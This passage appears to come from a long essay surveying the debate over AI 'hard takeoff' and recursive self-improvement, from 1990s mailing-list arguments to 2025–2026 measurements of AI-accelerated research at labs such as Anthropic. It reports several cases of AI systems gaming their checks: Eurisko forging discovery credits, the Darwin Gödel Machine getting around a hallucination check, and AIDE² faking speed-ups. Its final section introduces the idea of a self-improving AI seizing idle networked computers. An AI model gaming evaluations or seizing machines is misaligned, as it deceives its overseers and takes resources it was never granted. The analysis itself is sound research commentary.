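John Clark, also on the list, had a better reply. He suggested that even if progress does need a billion small insights, the rate of discovering them could increase astronomically. A hard takeoff doesn't require large steps, since an AI that made tiny improvements fast enough would get just as far. Hanson answered that he would need to hear why the rate should rise so much. When Clark argued that an AI could pass on acquired improvements directly, as cultures do and genes do not, Hanson agreed that this would make progress faster, all else equal. They still disagreed about how fast it would be and whether all else was equal.

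Clark's reply makes the size of each improvement much less important than Hanson and Yudkowsky had assumed. But small improvements are harder to detect than large ones, so the AI may need more tests to find out whether each change has helped.

### Asking for the theory

On 17 September Hanson pressed Yudkowsky to argue either from analogies or from a theory. If some analogies were relevant, Hanson wanted to know which, and he listed candidates including the evolution of the biosphere, animal learning, the growth of cities and advances in computer hardware. If none were relevant, he wanted Yudkowsky to state the theory concisely and say who else used it and what empirical support it could have. Hanson had some reason to be irritated, because Yudkowsky had called this "not a time for analogic reasoning" and then argued from Cro-Magnons, printing presses and the history of AI.

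Yudkowsky objected to the suggestion that he was alone in expecting a "Strong Singularity". He named the roboticist Hans Moravec and Drexler as others who did, and said he couldn't think of a major technologist in the area who had heard of the idea and preferred the soft version. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, asked whether they all meant the same thing by the term and why, if so many people agreed, he could find no coherent analysis that had gone through editorial review.

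Hanson said the series in which AIs double their own speed in ever shorter intervals was the closest thing to a coherent argument he had seen. He objected that the world's population had tripled since 1930, but the doubling time of computer hardware had not shortened to match. He also doubted that anyone would expect the doubling time to halve if the industry hired twice as many hardware researchers the next year. Yudkowsky replied that he did not consider the series a plausible scenario. He had meant it to illustrate positive feedback and to show that once AIs can affect the speed of progress, "the *human* progress curve" no longer applies.

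He then estimated that the Singularity would follow between one hour and one year after he had an AI with superhuman scientific and technical ability. The longest time in that range is almost 9,000 times the shortest. He said the estimate relied on an amateur's grasp of nanotechnology and similar technologies, so he had not derived it from the self-improvement loop alone.

When Hanson dismissed one of Yudkowsky's posts as "suggestive prose", Yudkowsky replied that it was only a selection from a summary, and that *Coding a Transhuman AI* contained the full, technically detailed speculation. No running program implemented that design, and the closest Yudkowsky came to an observation was his claim that all current AIs either improved easily or had great difficulty improving. None of those AIs had taken off, so they were evidence of bottlenecks but not of what would happen once an AI got past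 them.

### Better at what?

Finney also pointed out that a machine designing a better machine needs a way to tell that the new one is better. IQ tests would stop working once the AIs became too intelligent for them, and he asked how he could judge an intelligence greater than his own. He also worried that each new machine would be a new individual that its creators understood poorly. If one of them developed a hobby, it might skew the skills of later machines towards the superhuman equivalent of making anagrams.

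On 12 September Yudkowsky answered that a seed AI would redesign itself one module at a time rather than design a whole new mind, and that modules are easy to test. The AI could measure how fast a module ran, how deeply it searched or, for a new chess module, whether it could beat Deep Blue. It could judge itself as a whole by how well it redesigned modules. At first it would leave its goals unchanged. If it reached a dead end, it could backtrack.

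This works as long as the modules are separate. But Yudkowsky also thought the decisive breakthrough would come when the AI redesigned its architecture, which changes how the parts work together, and a chess score wouldn't show whether a new architecture thinks better. He knew of this problem. *Coding a Transhuman AI* says that measuring efficiency at self-enhancement leads to circular logic, but it limits the claim to systems that are trained rather than designed and don't divide easily into modules, a description that fits the large neural networks people eventually built.

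Finney's last objection was that there might be a ceiling. If intelligence is a matter of searching through possible solutions, ten times the computing power might bring only a modest improvement. For example, if a problem offers ten options at every step, looking d steps ahead means checking 10ᵈ sequences, so ten times the computing power lets the AI look only one step further. Yudkowsky replied that quantum computing should, at least in theory, handle such exponential searches. This was too optimistic, because for a search with no structure to exploit, a quantum computer reduces the number of operations only to roughly the square root, from 10ᵈ to 10^(d/2). The AI could look about twice as far ahead with the same number of operations, but the number needed would still grow exponentially with d.

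He could have answered that intelligent minds don't search blindly. A strong chess player considers a handful of moves and ignores the rest, and an AI that learned to ignore more bad options could gain a lot without extra computing power. Finney's argument doesn't show where such gains would stop. In July 2001 a contributor to Extropians wondered about an unknown "intelligence 'speed of light'" that would make growth level off in an S-shaped curve, though he said he was only considering the idea, not proposing it. Such a limit would prevent a hard takeoff only if it lay close to human ability, because with a much higher limit the AI would pass people long before growth slowed.

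### Learning at the world's pace

Yudkowsky expected an AI to understand its own code because people had written that code on purpose. Leitl contradicted him in September 1999, writing that "human-coded AI will never become relevant". He expected AI to come from artificial life methods, in which researchers set up the conditions and let programs evolve on massively parallel hardware. Programs that evolve this way may be as hard to understand as brains.

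An AI that can't understand its own design has no particular advantage in improving it, which threatens the self-improvement loop. A later post in the thread gives someone else's argument that if programmers can achieve intelligence with fairly comprehensible techniques, an AI can understand its own operation, and a rapid singularity follows with essentially no chance for humanity to keep up. Both sides agreed that a great deal depended on whether an intelligent program would be comprehensible, but they disagreed about whether it would be.

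Goertzel also expected self-modification to come late, for a different reason. In June 2002, in an SL4 thread originally called "How hard a Singularity?", he argued that intelligent, goal-directed rewriting of one's own code is harder than mastering human language, so an AI would learn from people well before it could drastically improve itself. It would learn largely by working on problems with them, as mathematicians pick up strategies from other people's proofs and programmers learn from other people's code. He thought learning to program would be a lot slower without those examples.

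His correspondent, who largely shared Yudkowsky's view, found this "extremely odd". The correspondent argued that an AI "lives right next to source code", can experiment with it quickly, and can find its own solutions using its own concepts, while human language refers to an outside world and relies on concepts that suit human senses. Goertzel replied that writing code requires very complex inferences, which is why most people can't do it, while ordinary conversation mostly requires simple thinking about a wide range of things.

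They were partly talking about different skills. An AI can quickly learn on its own whether a program runs and whether it runs faster than before, but it may need experience in the world to learn whether a change has made it wiser about the world. Goertzel's argument is stronger for this second kind of change, which also matters most for a takeoff. His argument still allows a hard takeoff, because he put the AI's education before its drastic self-improvement, and the slow part might be over by the time the fast part began.

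Peter Voss, another AI developer, thought the learning process itself would cause delay. According to Tim Tyler's talk on the speed of takeoff, Voss argued that an agent learns by doing an experiment, looking at the result and designing another, and that real-world experiments take time. Tyler replied that some experiments don't need the real world. An AI learning to play Go can play in a simulation, and others can use virtual worlds. He added that experiments in molecular nanotechnology could run very fast.

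Go is an unusually favourable case for simulation because its rules define everything that can happen. Simulation helps less when the AI doesn't yet know the rules, and people often run experiments to discover them. If each round of self-improvement needs a day-long test in the outside world, fifty rounds take at least fifty days, however fast the AI thinks between tests.

### Complex systems

In August 2006 Richard Loosemore collected a series of his arguments against Yudkowsky's approach in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (Loosemore, 2006). He began with systems made of many simple parts that interact and adapt. Most behave chaotically or get stuck, but a few produce orderly behaviour that nobody seems able to derive from the rules for the parts. In Conway's Game of Life, for instance, a few simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off, and moving shapes such as gliders appear.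 Loosemore thought no equation would ever produce a list of all such shapes from those rules.

Loosemore argued that anyone who designs a mind from its smallest mechanisms has the same problem. Yudkowsky favoured Bayesian reasoning, in which a mind revises its degrees of belief by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. Loosemore accepted that an intelligent system might look Bayesian from outside, but he denied that this was a reason to build it out of Bayesian parts. He argued that the parts might work well for a while on knowledge the programmers had carefully arranged, until the whole system "gradually seizes up".

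Yudkowsky replied by betting that he could describe how an ideal Bayesian system with infinite computing power would reproduce any three subtleties of real intelligence that Loosemore named. Loosemore answered that Ptolemy's followers could have made the same offer about the planets, because with enough epicycles (circles moving on circles) they could match any path in the sky. They would still have been wrong about why the planets moved. This criticism is fair, because describing how a system with unlimited resources would reproduce some behaviour doesn't show how to build a machine that produces it.

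Loosemore was attacking a design method and the hope of guaranteeing that an AI would be safe. He wasn't arguing about the speed of takeoff, and he believed that other approaches could produce human-level AI. But his argument does affect how fast an AI could improve itself. He held that designers can't be sure what they have until a complete version "grows up" while interacting with a real environment. The same would be true of a seed AI redesigning itself. If it couldn't predict what a deep change would do, it would have to build the new version, let it learn, and observe the result. Each round would take as long as that learning, which might be minutes in a simulation or years in the world.

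Loosemore's evidence was less decisive than his tone suggested. He admitted in a postscript that he couldn't say a full Bayesian AI *must* be complex in this sense, only that there were "overwhelming indications" that it would be. Unpredictable systems can also improve by trial and error, as evolution demonstrates, so his argument is a reason to expect slower rounds of improvement, but not to expect the process to stop.

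### An AI that tries to stop

In December 2001, after Yudkowsky had mentioned people "in denial" of the hard-takeoff model, Spike Jones suggested that an AI might oppose further growth. In *how shall the singularity take off?*, Jones (2001) imagined an equation for the growth of knowledge with a term that had always been zero in human history but might become important once AIs were designing other AIs. Some misguided AI might then try to halt or reverse the process, as some people try to turn back the advance of knowledge. The result might be a soft takeoff, or several failed "Spikelets" before the real one.

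Jones's scenario would require the opposing AI to become powerful enough to stop the others in time. A single seed AI with no rivals would face no such opposition, although it might decide to stop improving itself, or pause as Yudkowsky's safety rule for a young AI required. Whether an AI chooses to continue depends on the goals its builders give it, so the scenario is a possible outcome rather than a general obstacle to fast self-improvement.

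### The debate of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. A book collects their posts, with contributions from Carl Shulman and James Miller. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools improve one another so quickly that it expects to leave the rest of the economy behind. He asked whether anyone should invest, and observed that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. This restated his 1998 point about easy gains.

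His real example was Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer whose group built computer tools and used them to build better ones. The group was very inventive, but it didn't grow faster than the rest of the world. Yudkowsky answered that the tools hadn't changed their users' brains. He had already drawn this distinction on SL4 in 2002, when he separated weak from strong self-improvement. It explains why Engelbart's group might improve more slowly than a seed AI, but it also means that no historical case can count against his view, since every inventor so far has had a human brain.

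Much of the debate concerned method. Hanson wanted to use abstractions that had already worked in other cases, chiefly those economists use to study growth and innovation. Yudkowsky thought these would fail when the thing doing the innovating changed, and preferred to reason from causes, even if this gave only vague forecasts. Hanson defended his approach in "Abstraction, Not Analogy", and Yudkowsky questioned it in "Whence Your Abstractions?"

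In the post that *hard takeoff* quotes, Yudkowsky predicted a discontinuity when an AI came to understand AI theory as human researchers do. He thought rewriting source code would not be enough. A commenter objected that Yudkowsky seemed to think AI would be mostly "written in the code", and compared this with the mistake Yudkowsky disliked in Cyc, a long-running project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. If most of a mind's ability lies in what it has learned, better code may be a small part of improving it. Hanson similarly thought intelligence depended mainly on knowing a great many things, which many separate groups would gather and trade.

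Both men expected AI to transform the world, but they differed over whether one project could get far ahead before others could copy it. Hanson thought this unlikely because he saw growth as social, an argument he had made in 1998. The difference matters in practice because, as the later retrospective *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts it, gradual change leaves room for people to correct mistakes, while a sudden takeoff requires everything needed to make the AI safe to be ready beforehand.

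### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky tried to restate the dispute so that evidence could settle it. He identified the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking an AI gets when it invests its thinking in faster computers, bigger computers or better algorithms. He proposed that everyone in the debate write down a curve for this return and say which curves they thought history had already ruled out.

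A simple formula, not Yudkowsky's own, illustrates what they would be arguing about. Suppose intelligence, I, speeds up the search for improvements in proportion to Iᵃ, while the remaining improvements get harder in proportion to Iᵇ. Then I grows at the rate dI/dt = cIᵐ, where m = a − b. The table starts with I = 1 and sets c = 1 per year.

| m | Time for I to grow from 1 to 10 | Time for I to grow from 100 to 1,000 |
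|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 months | 3 days |
| 1 | 2.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 0.5 | 4.3 years | 43 years |
| 0 | 9 years | 900 years |

Hanson's claim that greater ability and greater difficulty counteract each other is a claim about m. If they cancel exactly, m is 0 and growth is linear. Yudkowsky needed m to stay above 1 at least long enough to carry the AI far past human ability. In the table, the first tenfold gain takes between 11 months and nine years, depending on m, and a critic could easily attribute that difference to a wrong guess about c. The later gain varies far more, from three days to nine centuries.

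Yudkowsky looked for evidence in several places, including human evolution, the progress of computer hardware and the history of chess programs. Over a few million years, our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection would presumably not have kept enlarging them if the benefits had been falling off sharply. Yudkowsky concluded that returns on investment in cognition had probably not diminished steeply on the way to human intelligence.

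This argument uses human evolution more carefully than the Cro-Magnon argument of 1998, but it has two weaknesses. First, selection favors traits that lead to more offspring, so it may have strongly favored a slightly bigger brain because it helped its owner outwit other people, even if it was not much better at solving problems in general. Second, the evidence stops at the human level, where the disputed part of the curve begins.

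In the report, Yudkowsky also restated the dispute over method, using an argument by the economist Robert Lucas. Lucas had warned that a pattern in past economic data can break down when a government changes its policy, because people then behave differently. Yudkowsky thought that patterns of growth produced by human minds might break down in the same way when the minds changed. This is a good reason to distrust simple extrapolation, but it removes evidence for slow growth without adding any for fast growth. The same doubt applies to lessons drawn from the evolution of the brain.

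### What could settle the objections

Several of the disagreements are empirical. Researchers could measure how quickly easy gains run out by giving a program repeated chances to improve itself and recording the size of each gain. They could also measure how much time it spends waiting for tests, and whether improvements it makes in a simulation still help outside it. Goertzel's dispute was over whether a machine would learn code or language first, and Leitl's was over which kind of AI people would succeed in building. Loosemore himself asked for a working system and said it would be "extraordinarily interesting" if he turned out to be wrong.

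Finney's question is partly conceptual, because people have to decide what counts as an improvement before they can measure whether an AI has become more intelligent. A program that doubles its chess rating while getting worse at everything else has improved by some definitions but not others. Whether economic history is a fair guide to self-improving machines is also partly a conceptual question, because Hanson and Yudkowsky could agree on every fact about that history and still disagree about which facts were relevant. That disagreement would matter less if there were a long run of measurements from actual machines.

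## Tests of machine self-improvement, from Eurisko to 2026

The self-modifying program Yudkowsky cited in 2001 was Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat had begun writing in 1976. Most of the useful measurements date from 2025 and 2026, when AI systems had become good enough at programming to work on their own software and help train their successors.

### Eurisko and the game players

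Eurisko consisted of heuristics, or rules of thumb, some of which described how to use and change the others. One kind of rule made the program write a narrower version of any rule that occasionally helped but usually wasted time. Lenat said that the program produced nothing good for its first five years. It improved after he rebuilt it on a new representation language that made heuristics much easier to create and modify.

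Eurisko is best known for its success at a game. In 1981 Lenat used it to enter the US championship of Trillion Credit Squadron, a branch of the role-playing game Traveller in which players design war fleets on a fixed budget. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them stationary and lightly armoured with many small weapons, and it won. The organizers changed the rules extensively, but Eurisko won again in 1982 after finding that the new rules let a fleet destroy its own ships, which allowed Eurisko to keep much the same strategy. Officials said they would abolish the competition if Eurisko won a third time, and Lenat withdrew it.

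Lenat credited himself with about 60% of the first victory and Eurisko with 40%, and thought neither could have won alone. The game also suited Eurisko, because it could simulate battles from the written rules and every battle had a winner.

Eurisko never took off, partly because Lenat had to enter the concepts of each new field by hand. His frustration with that work led him to start Cyc. The program also had trouble judging its own rules. According to 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese survey of self-improving AI, Eurisko learned to forge contributions in the list of who had discovered what. Finney had asked in 1998 how a machine would know that its successor was better. Eurisko's forgeries show one difficulty, since a program can learn to score well without getting better at its task.

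Programs that learn games by playing themselves have improved at speeds closer to those the singularitarians expected. TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro completed at IBM in 1992, reached the level of a world-class backgammon player. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero went from random moves to beating a leading chess program after about four hours of training. But training improved AlphaZero's play, not the learning procedure its programmers had written, so in Yudkowsky's terms this was weak self-improvement.

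### Programs that rewrite coding agents

Recent experiments start from language models, large neural networks trained on text. A model's abilities lie in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary code around the model gives it tools and instructions, making it an agent that can write and test programs over many steps. This code is much easier to change than the weights.

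The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, changes only the outer code. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical agent that can rewrite any part of itself if it first proves the change beneficial. Engineers can almost never produce such a proof in practice. Researchers instead run the modified version and test whether it does better, according to the technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (2026). The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agents, has one modify its own code, and scores the result on programming problems. Its developers reported that its score on SWE-bench, a test made of real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. It also found a way around a check for hallucinations, meaning things the model has made up.

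The language model inside the agent stayed the same throughout. Yudkowsky had dismissed Engelbart's tool-building group as a precedent because better tools hadn't changed their users' brains, and the same objection applies here.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches for better algorithms. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the best versions are changed further. Google reported that AlphaEvolve made one piece of the code for training its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini, so this is a real feedback loop, though its effect is small.

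The start-up Weco made a stronger claim in July 2026 for its AIDE² system. One agent spent eight days rewriting another agent's code, and Weco said the result beat a version its engineers had tuned for two years. The run produced seven successive improvements, about one every 27 hours, and the gains carried over to tasks the system hadn't seen. Some of the apparent speed-ups were false, and hidden tests reduced the cheating but didn't eliminate it. These are the company's own results, and Weco claims only the lowest of three levels of recursive self-improvement. As 虎嗅网 points out, nobody has shown that the improved agent is better at improving another agent, which is what a takeoff would require.

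In some experiments, AI systems also change a model's weights. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes A-Evolve-Training, a system that tried different training methods on a language model with 30 billion parameters and used each result to plan the next experiment. Over four rounds, it raised the model's scores modestly. In RSI Arena, researchers gave ten agents a partly trained model and an experimental budget. According to *2027*, a personal blog post by therandomarchivist, all ten produced working assistants. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra trained the best one, which closed a median 76% of the gap to a reference model that had already had this training. This is impressive engineering, but it mostly repeats what people had already done.

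Yudkowsky thought the decisive step would come when an AI redesigned its own architecture. The closest test of this is AI4AI-Bench, where most agents still don't modify the core learning algorithm, according to 虎嗅网. Wen (2026) surveyed the field in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and found that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. Wen concluded that existing studies don't establish that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

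### What the laboratories report about themselves

The largest experiment is the ordinary work of the companies that build frontier models, and those companies supply most of the data on it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most, and every figure in this table is its own. The last row comes from its September 2026 index of research automation, and the others come from *When AI builds itself*, published that June.

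| Measure | Earlier | Later | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude | low single digits, before February 2025 | over 80%, May 2026 | counts lines, whatever their importance |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 1× in 2024 | 8×, spring 2026 | overstates productivity, by Anthropic's own account |
| Speed-up of a small training program | about 3×, May 2025 | about 52×, April 2026 | depends on how wasteful the starting code is |
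| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26%, late 2025 | 76%, May 2026 | another copy of Claude is the judge |
| Research tasks that Claude "leads" | under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | Anthropic's own models made the ratings |

The speed-up test is the closest to a seed AI's work, because the model rewrites code, runs it, times it and tries again. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. The resemblance is limited because people set the goal and the measure of success in advance, and because code has only so much waste to remove.

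Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents an open research problem, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% meant matching the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost roughly $18,000 in computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to improve them.

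Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction and asked Claude what it would have done. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise to 64% is evidence that the models improved, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the people it works with.

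Anthropic acknowledges large gaps in Claude's judgement when it has to choose goals, in both engineering and research. The company thinks people are still better at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach has reached a dead end, and says it is unclear whether today's training methods could give a model that judgement. But it argues that AI research would keep accelerating without that judgement, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well.

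OpenAI also publishes scores for its own models. On its internal index of self-improvement skills, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9%, against 41.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI hasn't published the full tasks or the formula, so the score can't be read as a percentage of progress toward a self-improving machine. In November 2026 it rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement, the first model with that rating it had released outside the company. According to therandomarchivist, Astra cut the training time of a small language model by an average of 42.87% in one test, compared with 14.59% for its sister model Sol.

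None of these tests measures the speed of research as a whole. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that more AI participation does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process of improvement. In the RAND Corporation paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (2026), Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They also found no systematic reporting on how much of the improvement in new models comes from AI-generated ideas.

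### An outside measurement at Anthropic

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests frontier models, tried to measure the overall effect. It spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. METR plotted Anthropic's models on it, including three unreleased ones, and found that the slope after October 2025 was 1.9 times as steep as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged more broadly that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought the true figure could be anywhere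 from 1.3 to 3, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

The acceleration might have had causes other than AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, considers the other possible causes, including a hiring spree, new data and a research breakthrough. Any of these might have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think they could explain why it had lasted. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the total pace of research has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made research about 1.8 times as fast.

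Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. The index favours tasks with clear answers, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore can't check the 80% figure, the part of the finding most relevant to self-improvement.

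Anthropic's employees gave much higher numbers. In informal polls in October, users of its best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Even so, 12 and 2 could both be right. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the other 45% unchanged, the whole job would take 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of the original time. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

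The company's statements changed during the autumn. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private version of the same document. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report that accompanied the model, also found no sustained doubling attributable to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5. The card for Haiku 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.7.

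In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, and thought Anthropic might have been too cautious about declaring it met. On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, observes that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

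Both METR and Anthropic described AI development as still run by people. METR heard that AI advanced research mainly by assisting people and only slightly through fully autonomous contributions, though it saw signs that these would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarized METR's view as that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to in the near future.

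### Whether the loop sustains itself

A self-improvement loop could double the pace of progress and still die out when outside inputs stop growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such a loop from self-sustaining acceleration, which it defines as progress that speeds up without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs.

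Their model has two main quantities, algorithmic efficiency (A) and the capability of the resulting AI models (C). A doubles when developers can train an equally good model with half the computing power. Better algorithms raise C, and more capable models help to find better algorithms. If A improves at a rate proportional to Aᵐ, as in the earlier formula for returns on cognitive reinvestment, its percentage growth rate rises when m is above 1. When m is below 1, the percentage rate falls, but A can keep growing.

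To connect this with data, they rewrite the condition as a product of three factors:

return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of efficiency > 1

They put the return to research at 1, because estimates suggest that algorithmic efficiency and the main research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the last factor at 6.5, using the Epoch index. The middle factor therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index must make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

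They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by spring 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that is a factor of 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09 per point. The product of the three factors is then about 0.6, too low to sustain acceleration. At 15% per point, the same 16 points would have made research about nine times as productive. Cunningham and his co-authors think even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, because it is self-reported.

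This is the best available calculation, but its answer depends heavily on one uncertain number. The same paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year when all stages of training are counted. If research inputs only triple in that time, the return to research is ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1. The required gain per point then falls from 15% to about 7%, so the reported 9% is enough. Faster growth in research inputs would lower the return and raise the required gain. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that inputs are growing faster than the calculation assumes.

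The 9% is also an average over a period in which the models changed a lot. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. If the doubling that employees reported in autumn 2026 were a true doubling of research productivity, it would meet the 15% condition as long as the models had improved by fewer than five points in the meantime. Those polls are weak evidence, but they show that a small change might be enough to alter the conclusion.

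Crossing the threshold might also produce only a temporary spurt. Suppose training involves two equally expensive processes and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by about half, and AI can't reduce it much further until it improves the other process. Progress may stall in a similar way if AI mainly improves things that are easy to test. AI could rapidly make code faster, because speed is easy to measure, but do much less for architecture, where the only convincing test may be to train a large model and see what it can do.

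### What would reveal a closed loop

So far, the feedback loop has relied on companies full of people and has taken months to produce measurable changes. These changes support the singularitarians' claim that AI would help to improve AI, and they count against the view that the feedback would stay negligible. They do not support the forecast of a takeoff within hours or days. If a hard takeoff had to make as much progress as Anthropic used to make in two years, finishing in a week would require research about 100 times as fast as before, whereas METR's central estimate of the speedup is a factor of 2.

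To test the stronger claim, researchers would give an AI system a fixed amount of computing power and leave it to improve itself, with nobody choosing its goals, correcting its code or adding data. They would save every version, then give the first and later versions the same new task, such as improving an unfamiliar model on the same computing budget, and compare the results on tests that none of the versions had seen. If a later version did the task better, it would have become better at making improvements, not just at its old tests.

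They would also need to record the size of each gain and how long it took. AIDE² found an improvement about every 27 hours. If each gain were 10% larger than the last, which nobody has shown, the 49 rounds needed for a thousandfold total in the earlier example would take about eight weeks. New frontier models take longer. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, roughly one a month, and has since promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. For a takeoff to last only hours, most of the gains would have to come from software changes that need no long training run, with each round taking minutes. Hidden tests would also have to show that the gains weren't shrinking.

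## Spare computing power and the seizure of networked computers

A program that improves itself by rewriting its own code still needs a computer that can run the result. The singularitarians had two reasons to think hardware would not limit such a program. They expected computers to match the human brain's processing power soon, perhaps long before anyone wrote the right program. And if the AI's own machine was too small, they thought it could take over some of the hundreds of millions of others on the Internet, many of which were idle and badly protected.

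### How much computing a brain does

Both reasons depend on how much computing human-level thought requires, and common estimates around 2000 differed by a factor of a thousand. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives an estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain.

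The last step is the weakest. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls scaling up from the same 10⁹ by counting neurons instead, which gave him 10¹³. His later figure works out to only 1,000 instructions per second per neuron. He admitted that this was probably too few to simulate a neuron, but he had in mind very efficient programs that imitate groups of a thousand neurons at once.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. He rounded the result, 2.5 × 10¹⁷, to 10¹⁷. He thought the true requirement couldn't be much higher and might be much lower, since large pools of neurons often fire together just to make a signal detectable above the noise. Yudkowsky also worked with a figure of about 10¹⁷. Kurzweil's figure in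 *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) was 2 × 10¹⁶, from 100 trillion connections at 200 calculations a second each.

In an October 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L, then the fastest supercomputer, had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. He also cited Blue Brain, a Swiss project to model neurons in fine detail, which would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second to simulate a whole brain. The last column below divides Blue Gene/L's speed by each estimate.

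| Estimate | Operations a second | Brains Blue Gene/L could run |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, from the retina | 10¹⁴ | 2.6 |
| Kurzweil, from connections | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 0.013 |
| Bostrom's upper figure, and Yudkowsky's | 10¹⁷ | 0.0026 |
| Blue Brain's level of detail | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.000013 |

Later estimates still differ. A review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, based partly on consultations with more than 30 experts, concluded that 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough. The research project AI Impacts (2016) collected estimates ranging from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵, with a median of 10¹⁸.

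### Hardware overhang

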